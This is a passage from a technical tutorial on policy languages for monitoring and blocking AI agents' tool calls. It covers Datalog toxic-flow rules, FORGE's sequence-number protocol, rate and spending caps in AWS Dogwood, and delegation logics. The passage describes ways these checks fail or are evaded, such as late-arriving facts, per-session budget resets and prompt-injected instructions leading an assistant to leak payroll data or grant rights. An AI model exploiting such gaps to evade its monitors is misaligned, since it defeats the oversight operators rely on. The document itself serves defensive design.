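              q <= p + 3.
Overdue(s) :- SensitiveInput(s), Event(s, _, p), Event(_, _, r),
              r > p + 3, not InTime(s).
```

The condition `r > p + 3` delays the report until the run has passed the deadline. The data arrives at event 5, so the last acceptable position is 8. `Overdue(5)` appears at event 9 and is stable because the entry at event 9 is too late to count. If the rule had allowed four positions, that entry would have been in time.

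Checking a deadline in seconds requires timestamps and regular clock events. Without clock events, nothing in the trace would show that the deadline had passed if the agent stopped working after the payroll read.

### What blocking can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy, and describes them as security automata. An automaton for "send no message after reading a file" stays in one state until the first read, then moves to another. The second state has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send stops the program.

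Schneider proves that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism must evaluate the current run alone, without information about its future. If it allows a bad prefix because a later step might repair it, the program may stop before that step.

One of his examples concerns a seller who has received payment. An automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may choose to do nothing. Likewise, after an agent reads a payroll file, a checker could refuse every call except `log_access`, but the agent could still end the run without making that call. If the log entry matters, the code that executes `read_file` should write it, so that the entry doesn't depend on the agent.

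A checker may be unable to enforce even a safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, since time keeps passing after the checker stops the program. If the limit is instead a number of execution steps, stopping the program prevents the violation. The `Overdue` rule counts positions, so a checker could enforce it by refusing further calls, provided that nothing else, such as a user's message, can add an event and use up a position.

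Schneider's mechanisms stop the program at the first attempted violation, whereas FORGE blocks the call, returns an explanation and lets the agent continue. Schneider notes that allowing this response in addition to termination does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

### Facts that arrive late

So far, each new fact has concerned a new event. With parallel tools or several agents, a fact about an earlier event can arrive after the checker has made a decision that depends on it. Suppose somebody did approve the email at event 7, but the row `ApprovalGranted(7)` reaches the checker only after it has evaluated event 8. The checker then blocks a permitted email. If the late row is `SensitiveInput(5)` instead, the toxic-flow rule doesn't match and the checker releases the payroll data.

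The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define the three verdicts relative to an observer, who may report true or false only if the observations so far are enough to know the answer. By that definition, the checker should have returned "?" in both cases and waited.

FORGE decides how long to wait by using sequence numbers. As Palumbo and colleagues describe it, the protocol works like this:

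1. When an instrumented operation produces an event, the recorder registers the event and its dependency edges before the operation returns.
2. The recorder gives each update to the event graph a higher sequence number than the last and sends the update to a pool of workers. Each worker is a Datalog evaluator with its own copy of the graph.
3. Each worker keeps track of the highest number it has absorbed.
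4. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE identifies the message that started it. The query carries the sequence number by which everything in that action's past was registered.
5. The worker waits until its copy has reached that number. It then evaluates the policy with facts about the action and the user's identity, and returns the verdict.

Suppose the payroll output is update 43 and the message proposing the email is update 46. A worker that has applied only 42 updates has no record of the payroll output and, without the protocol, would release the email. The protocol makes the worker wait until it has applied all updates through 46. This assumes that it applies updates in order and without gaps.

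The protocol guarantees only that the action's own past is complete. A rule about the whole system, such as "no agent may send email while another agent is handling payroll data", also depends on concurrent events. The worker may not have received those events yet, so the verdict can vary with timing.

Palumbo and colleagues also identify a case where even the record of the action's own past can be incomplete. An instrumented method may start several tasks at once, and those tasks may emit messages that no lower-level instrumentation records. For example, a research tool might start a task that reads the payroll file and passes the contents to a mailing agent while the tool is still running. If the recorder registers the read only when the tool returns, the read has no sequence number when the mailing agent proposes its email, so the worker cannot wait for it.

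Instrumenting the inner tasks would fix this. The checker could also delay every query until all running methods have returned, but if the research tool were waiting for the email to go out, the checker and the tool would both wait forever.

### Why negation needs coordination

Negation makes this waiting unavoidable, according to the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a result about distributed systems. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) states that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if the program is monotonic. Coordination here means messages that the machines must exchange however the data is divided among them, even if one machine holds all of it.

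"Keeping CALM: When Distributed Consistency Is Easy" compares two searches over graphs spread across several machines. The first looks for deadlocks, which are cycles of transactions waiting for one another. The machines share their edges, and any machine that finds a cycle can report it immediately, since more edges cannot break the cycle. The second is garbage collection, which looks for objects in memory that no path from the program's root reaches. A machine that finds no path to an object has to check with all the others, because one more edge could complete a path. Similarly, a query over an unfinished agent run can report that tainted text has reached an email as soon as it finds the path. It cannot conclude that an approval is missing while that approval could still be recorded.

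If the approval service and the checker are on different machines, the checker has the same facts in a run where nobody has approved the email as in a run where somebody has but the message is still on its way. If it answers without waiting, it gives the same answer in both runs and is wrong in one. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) proves the general result for a formal model of networked databases.

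The theorem applies to inline checks even if the policy has no `not`, because the decision to release an action contains one:

```
Release(a) :- Candidate(a), not Deny(a).
```

With positive rules, a checker can refuse an action `a` as soon as it derives `Deny(a)`, but it must wait for the rest of the action's past before releasing it. FORGE waits for the full past before doing either.

Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a way to limit waiting in an online shop. Several servers record changes to a customer's cart, and the checkout message may arrive before some of them. The customer's browser therefore attaches to the checkout message a list of all the changes it sent earlier, and each server processes those first. FORGE's sequence number serves the same purpose. The worker only has to check that it has received every update up to 46, which is much easier than checking that no more messages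 are on their way from any source.

Another way is to arrange the data so that a missing row shows that something has not happened yet. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that some non-monotone queries need no coordination if individual machines can determine that certain facts do not exist. If one service stores every approval for a run and writes each one before confirming it, it can report "no approval so far" without contacting any other machine.

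### Finding these failures in the log

To make such failures visible, a checker should store with every verdict the candidate action's position, the query's sequence number, the highest sequence number the worker had ingested, and the version of the domain facts. An auditor can then run the same rules on the finished trace. For rules that concern only the past, the audit should agree with the inline verdict on every call, so any disagreement points to a fault.

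| Fault | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| A negation covers future events | A violation disappears after an event with a later position |
| A rule about approvals lacks `Before` | The inline check reports an email and the audit does not; the approval's position is later than the email's |
| The run stopped without an end event | An unlogged read, no end event and no reported violation |
| An approval arrived late | The checker refuses a call, then allows an identical retry, with no new approval in between |
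| A sensitive output arrived late | The audit finds a violation in a call that the checker allowed; the output's position is earlier than the call's, but its sequence number is higher than the query's |
| Someone changed the domain facts | The audit and the inline check disagree on the same trace, and their versions of the domain facts differ |
| An update never reached the worker | A candidate action has no verdict, and the worker's highest number stays below the query's |

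User complaints are unlikely to reveal a wrongly released email, so the auditor has to rerun the rules even when everything seems to be working.

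## Counting calls and adding up amounts

So far, each rule has tested whether certain events exist. A limit of three messages in ten minutes, or of $100 a day, depends on how many events there are or what they add up to. Plain Datalog can manage small counts. This rule finds runs with at least three calls to a tool named `check_status`:

```
Repeated(z) :- Call(x, "check_status"), Call(y, "check_status"),
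               Call(z, "check_status"), x != y, x != z, y != z.
```

The inequalities stop a single call from matching all three variables, but the rule still matches every group of three calls six times, once in each order. Replacing the inequalities with `Before(x, y), Before(y, z)` leaves one match per group but misses groups in which parallel calls share a position.

Invariant Labs' *Loop Detection* uses the ordered form, with three variables joined by arrows, to catch an agent that keeps retrying a call. The guide describes such retries as having the same input and output each time, but the rule compares only the tool's name, so status checks on three different servers would also match.

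A rule that checks a limit of k calls needs k + 1 variables and k(k + 1)/2 inequalities. For a limit of 20 calls, the rule needs 21 variables and 210 inequalities, and such joins can be slow. Anyone who changes the limit has to rewrite the rule.

Budgets are harder to express, because $100 could be one payment or 10,000 payments of a cent, and each number of payments would need its own rule. A majority vote can involve any number of votes. Even a finite automaton can't check whether approvals outnumber refusals in a run of any length, because it would have to store a lead that can grow without limit, so non-recursive rules over event labels can't check this either.

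### Aggregates

An aggregate computes one value from all the matches of a condition. Let `Payment(c, a)` mean that call `c` pays amount `a`:

```
TooMany(n) :- n = count : { Call(c, "check_status") }, n >= 3.
Total(t)   :- t = sum a : { Payment(c, a) }.
```

The engine finds every combination of values that satisfies the conditions in braces, then counts the combinations or adds up `a` across them. If a variable also appears outside the braces, each of its values gets a separate result:

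```
Approvals(m, n) :- ExternalSend(m),
                   n = count : { ApprovalGranted(y), Before(y, m) }.
```

This gives the number of earlier approvals for each outside email, including `Approvals(8, 0)` if nobody approved event 8. A SQL query that only groups the approvals by email would return no row for event 8, so a rule that blocks emails with fewer than two approvals would fail to block that email.

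The condition `not Approved(a)` is the same as a count of zero, so aggregates need stratification just as negation does. Every relation inside an aggregate's braces must have a strictly lower level than the rule's head.

Recursion through an aggregate breaks this condition. Suppose someone wants to allow three payments and refuse the rest:

```
Allowed(c) :- Payment(c, _), n = count : { Allowed(d) }, n < 3.
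```

With four payments, the count of allowed payments starts at 0, so the rule allows all four. The count is then 4, so the rule no longer allows any of them. No set of allowed payments fits the rule, because the rule allows all four payments if the set has fewer than three members and none if it has three or more.

Adding `Before(d, c)` inside the braces makes each decision depend only on earlier ones. If the payments have different positions, the rule allows the first three and refuses the fourth. A stratification test based on relation names would still reject the program, because `Allowed` depends on a count of its own facts. An inline checker can avoid the problem by recording each decision as a base fact and counting those facts at the next payment.

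Some aggregates are safe inside recursion. The following rules treat an agent as suspect if at least two suspect agents have sent it messages:

```
Suspect(x) :- Flagged(x).
Suspect(x) :- Agent(x),
              n = count : { Suspect(y), SentTo(y, x) }, n >= 2.
```

Suppose someone has flagged agents A and B. Both have sent messages to C. B and C have sent messages to D, and D has sent one to E. The rules add C in round 2 and D in round 3, but they never add E because it has only one suspect sender. New suspects can raise `n` but never lower it, so once `n >= 2` is true it stays true. The set of suspects therefore only grows, and evaluation reaches a least fixpoint as in pure Datalog.

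The same reasoning applies when a sum of non-negative amounts must reach a limit, a maximum must exceed a limit, or a minimum must fall below a limit. It doesn't apply to `n = 2`, because a third suspect sender would make that condition false, or to averages and percentages. Some engines reject even the safe cases because they check only which relations depend on each other.

### Payments that merge into one

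Datalog's merging of identical rows, which can hide a second email, can also lose money from a total. Take payments of $40, $40 and $25, with these rules:

```
Amount(a) :- Payment(_, a).
Total(t)  :- t = sum a : { Amount(a) }.
```

`Amount` contains only 40 and 25, so the total is $65 instead of $105, and a $100 cap would not trigger. The earlier `Total` rule gives $105 because each payment has its own value of `c`. In SQL, `SUM(DISTINCT amount)` also incorrectly gives $65.

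Call ids can also repeat within a trace. In one of the sample traces that Invariant Labs provides for loop detection, three separate `check_status` calls all have the id "1". A recorder that used this id to identify events would store the three as one call, and a limit of two would never trigger. The recorder should therefore number the events itself.

Merging is useful when the rule should count people. If `ApprovedBy(8, p)` means that person `p` approved event 8, then `count : { ApprovedBy(8, p) }` counts a manager once even if they approved it twice.

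### Invariant Labs' `count`

In Invariant Labs' language, `count` tests how many assignments satisfy the block below it. One documented rule uses `count(min=3)` to report that an agent has allocated too many virtual machines. The rule fires on the third call, so the limit is two. In the sample trace, the agent makes one call and then requests two more in a single message. That message would raise the count from one to three, so an inline check would report a violation even though one of the two new calls was within the limit.

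The documented retry rule has an upper limit as well. With the variables renamed, it reads:

```
raise "Repeated status checks" if:
    (start: ToolCall)
    start is tool:check_status
    count(min=2, max=10):
        start -> (later: ToolCall)
        later is tool:check_status
```

The arrow in the rule doesn't require the calls to be consecutive, and the upper limit of ten has no effect on whether the rule fires. Invariant Labs incorrectly says that the minimum of three calls must be consecutive and that the rule does not fire if there are more than ten.

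The reason is that `start` can be any of the calls. With n calls in order, the call at place i has n − i later ones. The third from last therefore always has exactly two, which satisfies the count. Here is the case of twelve calls:

| Call chosen as `start` | Later calls | Within 2 to 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 | No |
| 2nd | 10 | Yes |
| 3rd to 9th | 9 to 3 | Yes |
| 10th | 2 | Yes |
| 11th | 1 | No |
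| 12th | 0 | No |

A rule fires if any assignment satisfies it, and nine assignments satisfy this one. Under the language's published definition, the rule therefore fires whenever n is at least 3. Running the package's `LocalPolicy` class on a trace of twelve calls would show whether the code follows that definition.

The upper limit works if the rule has no freely chosen first call:

```
raise "Between three and ten status checks" if:
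    count(min=3, max=10):
        (call: ToolCall)
        call is tool:check_status
```

All the calls now go into a single count, so the rule stops firing at the eleventh call. This is a strange way to detect loops, because the longest ones would go unreported. An inline check would still report the third call, but an audit of the finished trace alone would miss a loop of fifty calls. For detecting loops, the anchored rule's actual behaviour is better than its documented behaviour, and the simplest fix is to delete the maximum.

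### Three posts in ten minutes

Dogwood is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that adds conditions about earlier events to Cedar, a language for deciding whether to allow a single request. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists Dogwood macros for counts, counts of distinct values and sums over a time window. AWS runs Dogwood in AgentCore Policy, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls are allowed.

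In an AWS demonstration described in Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, an agent that handles technical incidents may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent knows to wait. A condition for this limit, adapted from the rate limit in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, looks like this:

```
exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
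        where (formerly within 10m
            (Action::"Slack___post_message"::request{
                eventResource: resource } && tp(t)))) == n
    && n > 3
```

The condition belongs in a `forbid` rule. `formerly within 10m` finds matching requests from the last ten minutes, `tp(t)` gives each one's point in the history, and `count` counts those points. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the request under evaluation is included in the count. At the third post, `n` is therefore 3 and the rule does nothing. At the fourth, `n` is 4 and the rule blocks the post. With `n >= 3`, the agent could make only two posts.

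It is less clear what happens after a refusal. AWS's documentation describes `request` events as records of authorised requests and `error` events as records of denied or failed ones, which suggests that a refused post drops out of the count. But the engine must already have a `request` event for the post when it counts, and the documentation does not state that a refusal removes it. The difference matters to an agent that retries:

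| Minute of post | Count if refused posts drop out | Count if they remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, allowed | 1, allowed |
| 4 | 2, allowed | 2, allowed |
| 8 | 3, allowed | 3, allowed |
| 9 | 4, refused | 4, refused |
| 11 | 3, allowed | 4, refused |
| 15 | 3, allowed | 4, refused |

In the right-hand column, the agent's retries keep it locked out until it pauses long enough. A team can find out which column applies by sending these six requests. It should also test a post exactly ten minutes after an earlier one.

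### A hundred dollars a day

A spending cap replaces `count` with `sum`. For a cap of $100 a day, with amounts in whole dollars, the condition becomes:

```
exists (total: Long).
    (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint).
        where (formerly within 24h
            (Action::"Bank___pay"::request{
                eventResource: resource,
                input.amount: amt } && tp(t)))) == total
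    && total > 100
```

The variable `t` serves the same purpose as the event identifier in Datalog. It distinguishes two payments of the same amount as long as they occur at different time points.

If the agent pays $40, $35 and $25, then tries to pay $1 more, the totals are 40, 75, 100 and 101, so the rule allows the first three payments and refuses the last. With `total >= 100`, it would refuse the $25 payment. AWS uses `>=` in its example, where a threshold of 3,000 allows two transfers of 1,000 and refuses the third.

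The 24-hour window moves with each request. If the agent paid the $40 at 9:00 on Monday and the rest that afternoon, it can spend $40 again shortly after 9:00 on Tuesday. A calendar-day budget would need windows tied to the clock, which InfoQ reports are on Dogwood's roadmap. AgentCore's longest window is 24 hours, so it can't enforce a weekly budget this way.

A cap can also fail in less obvious ways:

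- **A second `permit` rule.** AWS shows another cap written as a condition on a `permit` rule. Any other `permit` that covers the same payment would let it through, whereas a `forbid` overrides every `permit`.
- **Negative amounts.** If the policy lets through a request to pay −$50, that request lowers the total even if the bank then rejects it. A separate rule should refuse amounts of zero or less.
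- **Summing responses.** InfoQ gives AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers requested at once under a $5,000 cap. None has finished yet, so a sum over `response` events is zero each time and all three go through. A sum over requests reaches $6,000 at the third and stops it.

Summing only responses fails even when the agent makes the transfers one at a time. At the third request, the completed transfers total $4,000, which is under the cap, and the current request has no response yet, so the policy would have to add its amount separately. The drawback of summing requests is that failed transfers also count toward the cap.

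### Starting again from zero

In AgentCore, each count or sum covers a single session, and the program that sends the request supplies the session's identifier in a header. A caller can therefore spend $1,000 under a $100 cap by spending $100 in each of ten sessions. AWS says its rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The limit is more useful if trusted code sets the identifier and the agent can't change it, but even then each new session has its own budget.

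A routine update that adds or changes a temporal policy has the same effect, because AWS ends the active sessions governed by that policy engine and their replacements start with empty histories. An agent that has spent its $100 by noon could therefore spend another $100 after an update. The payment service should enforce any firm daily limit, because it keeps one total for the account.

### Which counts can change later

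A limit on the whole run gives a stable violation if the count or total can only rise. For limits that look back from a particular event, the same conditions apply as for negation:

| Violation | Can a later event remove it? |
|---|---|
| The run has at least three status checks | No |
| The run has between three and ten status checks | Yes, the eleventh check |
| Payments in the run total more than $100 | Only a negative amount, such as a refund |
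| This payment took the last 24 hours' total above $100 | No |
| The run has fewer than two approvals | Yes, the second approval |
| Fewer than two approvals came before this email | No |
| Most votes so far are refusals | Yes, further approvals |

A majority becomes stable once the remaining votes can't reverse it. If five named reviewers each vote once, three refusals are enough. The rule has to compare the number of refusals with the total number of reviewers, rather than with the number of votes received so far.

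## Stating who may authorise an agent

The payroll rules check what an agent has read and whether somebody approved its email. They take for granted that the agent may use its tools at all, and that permission has to start with a person. Dana may read the vendor's document. She lets her assistant read it for her, and the assistant may hand the job to a second agent. Recursive rules can follow this chain much as they follow taint:

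```
Root("dana", "read_vendor", 2).

Grant(21, "dana", "assistant", "read_vendor", 1).
Grant(22, "assistant", "reader", "read_vendor", 0).
Grant(23, "reader", "helper", "read_vendor", 0).

May(x, r, d) :- Root(x, r, d).
May(y, r, d) :- Grant(_, x, y, r, d), May(x, r, e), d < e.
```

The first `Grant` row means that in event 21 Dana gave the assistant the right to read the document and to pass that right on for at most one further step. The rules derive `May` for Dana with limit 2, the assistant with limit 1 and the reader with limit 0. The helper gets nothing, because 0 is not less than 0. If the assistant had written a limit of 5 into its grant, the grant would have had no effect. The rules take every limit from a recorded row and create no new numbers, so evaluation ends even if two agents keep granting each other the same right.

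The limit controls who holds the right, but it doesn't stop the helper from asking the reader to open the document and send back the contents.

A company that runs all the agents can record these grants itself. If the agents and the file server belong to different organisations, each organisation needs a way to check the others' statements. Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum's *Delegation Logic* describes this problem, called trust management, as deciding whether a set of credentials proves that a request complies with a policy.

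### Quoting what others say

*Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002) proposes a language in which each party has its own Datalog program and its own pair of cryptographic keys. A party signs a statement to export it. The importing program stores the statement in quoted form as `k says s`, where `k` is the signer's public key and `s` is the statement. A quoted statement has no effect until a rule uses it.

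In DeTreville's example, a service lets employees of a company called BigCo read a file, and BigCo's HR department relies on the HR department of its research lab to identify the lab's staff. Here is the policy in full, with names in place of keys:

```
// The service's own rules
Can(x, "read", "file_r") :- Employee(x, "bigco").
Employee(x, "bigco")     :- "bigco_hr" says Employee(x, "bigco").

// Signed by BigCo HR
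"bigco_hr" says Employee(x, "bigco") :- "bigco_hr" says Employee(x, "lab").
"bigco_hr" says Employee(x, "lab")   :- "lab_hr" says Employee(x, "lab").

// Signed by the lab's HR
"lab_hr" says Employee("john", "lab").
```

To translate this into Datalog, DeTreville makes the speaker an extra argument and uses a placeholder for the service itself:

```
Can("local", x, "read", "file_r") :- Employee("local", x, "bigco").
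Employee("local", x, "bigco")     :- Employee("bigco_hr", x, "bigco").
Employee("bigco_hr", x, "bigco")  :- Employee("bigco_hr", x, "lab").
Employee("bigco_hr", x, "lab")    :- Employee("lab_hr", x, "lab").
Employee("lab_hr", "john", "lab").
```

Evaluation starts from the last line and derives John's permission in round 4. If the lab's HR department also signed a statement that Mallory works for BigCo, the new row would start with "lab_hr", but no rule accepts the lab's statements about BigCo as a whole. Binder also adds the signer's name to the head of every imported rule, so nobody can sign a rule that attributes a statement to someone else.

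According to DeTreville, SD3, published a year earlier, allowed only facts in certificates. With SD3, BigCo HR could have sent the service a certificate that John is an employee, but not its rule for trusting the lab.

### Roles, thresholds and depth

Other languages added ready-made forms of delegation. Li's thesis *Delegation logic* extends Datalog with limits on delegation depth and with thresholds, such as requiring any two of three managers. The RT languages, which Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework*, introduced, let each party define its own roles and build them from other parties' roles. For example, a publisher can give a discount to the students of every university it recognises:

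```
Preferred("publisher", y) :- University("publisher", z), Student(z, y).
```

Each university decides who its students are. A company could likewise accept whichever agent each department names as its assistant, without keeping a central list.

A simple limit on delegation depth can fail when parties write their own rules. Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2006), in *SecPAL*, found this problem in Delegation Logic. Suppose a file server lets the assistant name the readers of a file but forbids it to delegate that choice. If the assistant writes a rule that anyone "vetted" may read the file and lets a contractor decide who is vetted, the contractor controls access to the file despite the ban.

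SecPAL closes this gap. Its syntax is close to English, and it marks each delegation as `can say0`, which forbids further delegation, or `can say∞`, which allows it:

```
Files says Assistant can say0 x can read offer
Assistant says x can read offer if x is vetted
Assistant says Contractor can say∞ x is vetted
Contractor says Helper is vetted
```

The Datalog translation gives each statement a flag. Here "own" means that the speaker reached the statement without relying on anyone else, and "any" also allows delegation. Without SecPAL's rules for aliases, and with the delegations written directly into the rules, the translation is:

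```
CanRead("files", "any", x)    :- CanRead("assistant", "own", x).
CanRead("assistant", k, x)    :- Vetted("assistant", k, x).
Vetted("assistant", "any", x) :- Vetted("contractor", "any", x).
Vetted("contractor", k, "helper").
```

The rules derive `CanRead("assistant", "any", "helper")` but never the "own" version, so the server refuses the helper. SecPAL can't stop the assistant from privately asking the contractor for a name and then signing the permission itself.

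The last line of the translation has a variable in its head and no body, which ordinary Datalog forbids. Becker and colleagues allow it because they divide arguments into inputs and outputs, and the query always supplies a value for `k`. Becker and Mackay (2011) use the same division to add features to Datalog-based policy languages more generally.

DKAL, a successor to SecPAL, lets parties address statements to particular recipients, who can then quote them to others. Binder allows only one level of quotation, so a Binder program can't import a statement of the form "the assistant says that Dana says X".

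### Credentials that someone leaves out

A requester usually chooses which credentials to present, which makes negation dangerous in a permission rule:

```
Can(x, "read", f) :- Employee(x, "bigco"), File(f), not Suspended(x).
```

If the service relied on employees to present their own suspension notices, a suspended employee could get in by not presenting one. Binder has no negation, so withholding a statement can never increase anyone's access. But Binder alone can't express revocation, because a new statement can't cancel an old permission. DeTreville considers giving statements an expiry date, requiring a fresh statement for each use, and checking a shared record of whether a statement is still valid. Expiry suits agents well, since a grant can end with the task.

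SecPAL allows `not` in the final query, after the recursive rules have finished. A query can use it to require that the manager who authorises a payment is not the one who initiated it. Applying `not` at this stage avoids the circular definitions that negation can cause, but it does not by itself prevent someone from gaining access by withholding a credential. The payment rule is safe because the service records who initiated each payment, so the authorising manager cannot withhold that information.

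Becker and colleagues handle revocation by removing revoked statements before evaluating the query. They don't let one revocation cancel another, because that could produce the same contradictions as two rules that negate each other.

### Permissions for whole folders and time periods

A person may want to grant access to everything in a folder, including files that don't exist yet. Plain Datalog would need a row for each file. Li and Mitchell, in *Datalog with Constraints*, instead let one fact carry conditions that cover any number of values. Adapted to the assistant, their example looks like this:

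```
MayRead("dana", x, f, t) :- MayRead("assistant", x, f, t),
                            under(f, "vendor/"), 9 <= t, t <= 17.

MayRead("assistant", "reader", f, t) :- under(f, "vendor/2026/"),

15 <= t, t <= 19.
```

The first argument is the party that grants the permission. Dana accepts the assistant's grants for vendor files between 9:00 and 17:00. The assistant lets the reader open the 2026 files between 15:00 and 19:00. Together, the rules let the reader open the 2026 files on Dana's authority between 15:00 and 17:00.

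Li and Mitchell show that such rules stay tractable for folders and for ranges of numbers. Two folders are either nested or separate, so combining two folder conditions never produces a new one. Ranges can overlap, but one can cut them into a limited number of pieces and work with those. Rules with conditions on arbitrary sets can be intractable. In Li and Mitchell's counterexample, n² rules produce nⁿ facts, so 100 rules could produce ten billion facts.

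KeyNote, an older trust-management language, allows general integer arithmetic. Checking a single request is easy, but Li and Mitchell show that no algorithm can compute the full set of requests that a KeyNote policy permits. An auditor therefore can't always find out whether a policy permits anything.

Becker and Sewell's language Cassandra lets users choose the constraints, so the computation needed to evaluate a policy depends on that choice. SecPAL accepts almost any test that runs in polynomial time, but every variable in the test must have a value before the test runs. SecPAL therefore rejects "Alice can read x if x is under docs", because nothing gives x a value. Instead, the policy grants Alice read access to the docs folder, and the query checks whether the requested file is inside it.

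### Requests that change the record

Becker and Nanz (2007), in *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies*, note that ordinary code often updates the stored facts after the policy has allowed a request, which puts part of the policy outside the rules. Their language includes those updates. In slightly simplified notation, the two-manager rule becomes:

```
initPay(x, p) <- isMgr(x), not hasBeenInit(p)
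                 then +hasBeenInit(p), +hasInitPay(x, p)

authPay(x, p) <- isMgr(x), hasBeenInit(p), not hasInitPay(x, p)
                 then +hasBeenAuth(p)
```

A plus sign adds a fact to the stored state if the request succeeds. Negation applies only to stored facts, and recursive rules can't trigger updates, because the result could otherwise depend on the order of evaluation. Becker and Nanz also provide a proof system for finding which sequences of requests lead to a given state. In an online film shop, for instance, it can show that no sequence lets a customer play a film without buying it.

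Agents create a loophole in the payment rule. If two agents act for the same manager and both count as managers, one can initiate a payment and the other can authorise it. The rule should compare the people in the `ActsFor` rows instead of the agents' names.

Later work allows larger changes and policies that depend on time. Becker's *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* presents a language that can remove many facts at once, which would make it possible to cancel everything an agent had passed on. Garg and Pfenning's *Stateful Authorization Logic* combines `says` with system state and explicit time.

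### An approval for one session

FORGE's policy for MALADE, the system that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes, combines a user's role with an approval found in the event graph. An agent called `FDAHandler` queries drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). With some names simplified, the rules that Palumbo and colleagues use are:

```
Allow(a) :- Queries(a, "api.fda.gov"), Current(m),
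            SentByAgent(m, "FDAHandler"),
            DependsSameAgent(m, r), ApprovesFDAUsage(r),
            HasRole("fda-access").

ApprovesFDAUsage(r) :- ToolResult(r, "register_fda_usage", _),
                       ConfirmationResponse(r).
```

Here `m` is the message that led to the query and `r` is the approval. The role belongs to the user behind the request, while the approval belongs to one session of the agent. A typical run goes like this:

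| Step | Session | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | `FDAHandler` queries a drug label | Blocked, no approval |
| 2 | A | It calls `register_fda_usage` and receives confirmation | |
| 3 | A | It repeats the query | Allowed |
| 4 | B | Another agent delegates a new question, and `FDAHandler` queries a label | Blocked, the approval belongs to A |

With ordinary `DependsOn` edges, step 4 could pass. The answer from session A depends on the approval, and the agent that received this answer wrote the question for session B. A recursive rule could follow those links back to the old approval. `DependsSameAgent` prevents this by staying within one session.

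The rule ignores the arguments of the approval call, so one approval covers every later label query in the session, whichever drug it concerns.

A separate exception allows the main program to look up drug codes when no agent message led to the request. If the recorder lost the link between an agent's message and the request it led to, the exception might allow that request too.

### Rego, Cedar and Biscuit

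Becker and colleagues wrote in 2006 that declarative authorisation systems were little used, and named poor usability as a major obstacle. The developers of Soutei, an access-control system built on Binder, found many links to the Binder paper but no real applications. Some of the same ideas have since become more widely used in other languages.

Rego, the policy language of Open Policy Agent, was inspired by Datalog and extends it to nested JSON data. Its compiler rejects recursive rules, so the `May` rules would not run in Rego. The built-in function `graph.reachable` can follow a chain of grants of any length, but it does not check a depth limit at each step. A policy author can work around this by making each agent-limit pair a separate node and linking one node to another only if the limit falls.

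Cedar is narrower than Datalog because its policies can't define new relations. They can only test the requester, the action, the resource and some details of the request. Cedar's `in` operator follows group membership through any number of levels, but the application has to supply the groups. A team that wants delegation chains must therefore compute them before it calls Cedar or represent them as groups. In return, as Palumbo and colleagues note, Cedar has a formally verified evaluation algorithm.

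Biscuit is closer to Binder. It puts Datalog facts and conditions inside a signed token, which its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer:

```
// First block, signed by the company's login service
user("dana");
right("read", "vendor/offer.txt");
right("read", "hr/payroll.csv");

// Block added by the assistant for the reader agent
check if resource($f), $f.starts_with("vendor/");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-07T18:00:00Z;
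```

The file server adds facts about the requested file and the current time, then tests every check. The reader can open the vendor's document until 18:00 but can't open the payroll file. The reader can't remove the assistant's block without invalidating the token. If it adds a `right` fact, the server's rules ignore that fact by default. But anyone who obtains a copy of the token can use it unless a check ties it to a particular agent.

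### Valid permission, bad instructions

All the credentials in the payroll run could be valid. Dana may send email, she has passed that right to her assistant, and the assistant signs its own request. A signature identifies the key that made it, but it doesn't show that the idea came from a stranger's document. Palumbo and colleagues observe that systems such as Rego and Cedar base decisions mainly on identity, groups and resource attributes, whereas FORGE can also use the events that led to an action. Both kinds of information fit in one policy, because a derived `Deny` overrides an `Allow`:

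```
Allow(c) :- Call(c, "send_email"), By(c, x), May(x, "send_email", _).
Deny(c)  :- ExternalSend(c), Tainted(c), HasSecret(c).
```

An injected instruction could also persuade the assistant to give another agent a right it should not have. The `Grant` rows carry event numbers, so the delegation rule can reject grants that depend on untrusted text:

```
May(y, r, d) :- Grant(g, x, y, r, d), May(x, r, e), d < e,
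                not Tainted(g).
```

With FORGE's edges, this rule rejects every grant an agent makes after untrusted text has entered its conversation, so the assistant would have to delegate before opening the vendor's document. The rule could also accept a grant it should reject if an `UntrustedInput` label is missing, a danger that Binder avoids. The policy could instead require Dana to confirm each grant, but she would have to answer more requests.

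## Choosing between Datalog and a temporal language

Most of the rules so far compare positions in a trace. A rule with a time limit, such as one hour, also needs clock times. Temporal languages have operators for time limits, while Datalog needs an extra relation and a comparison. Suppose a bank lets its agent transfer money only to an account the agent has looked up within the last hour, to prevent it from paying an account number it invented. The tool `look_up` returns an account number, and `transfer` takes the destination account as its argument `to`.

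| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `look_up` returns account A-17 | |
| 10:20 | `transfer` to A-17 | Allowed |
| 10:30 | `transfer` to B-42 | Refused, no lookup |
| 11:05 | `transfer` to A-17 | Refused, the lookup is 65 minutes old |

### One rule in three languages

In the Datalog version, `Time(e, s)` means that event `e` happened at second `s`, and `Result(o, n, v)` means that field `n` of output `o` has the value `v`.

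```
Fresh(c)     :- Call(c, "transfer"), Arg(c, "to", v), Time(c, t),
                Output(o, b), Call(b, "look_up"), Status(o, "ok"),
                Result(o, "account", v), Time(o, s),
                Before(o, c), t - s <= 3600.
Violation(c) :- Call(c, "transfer"), not Fresh(c).
```

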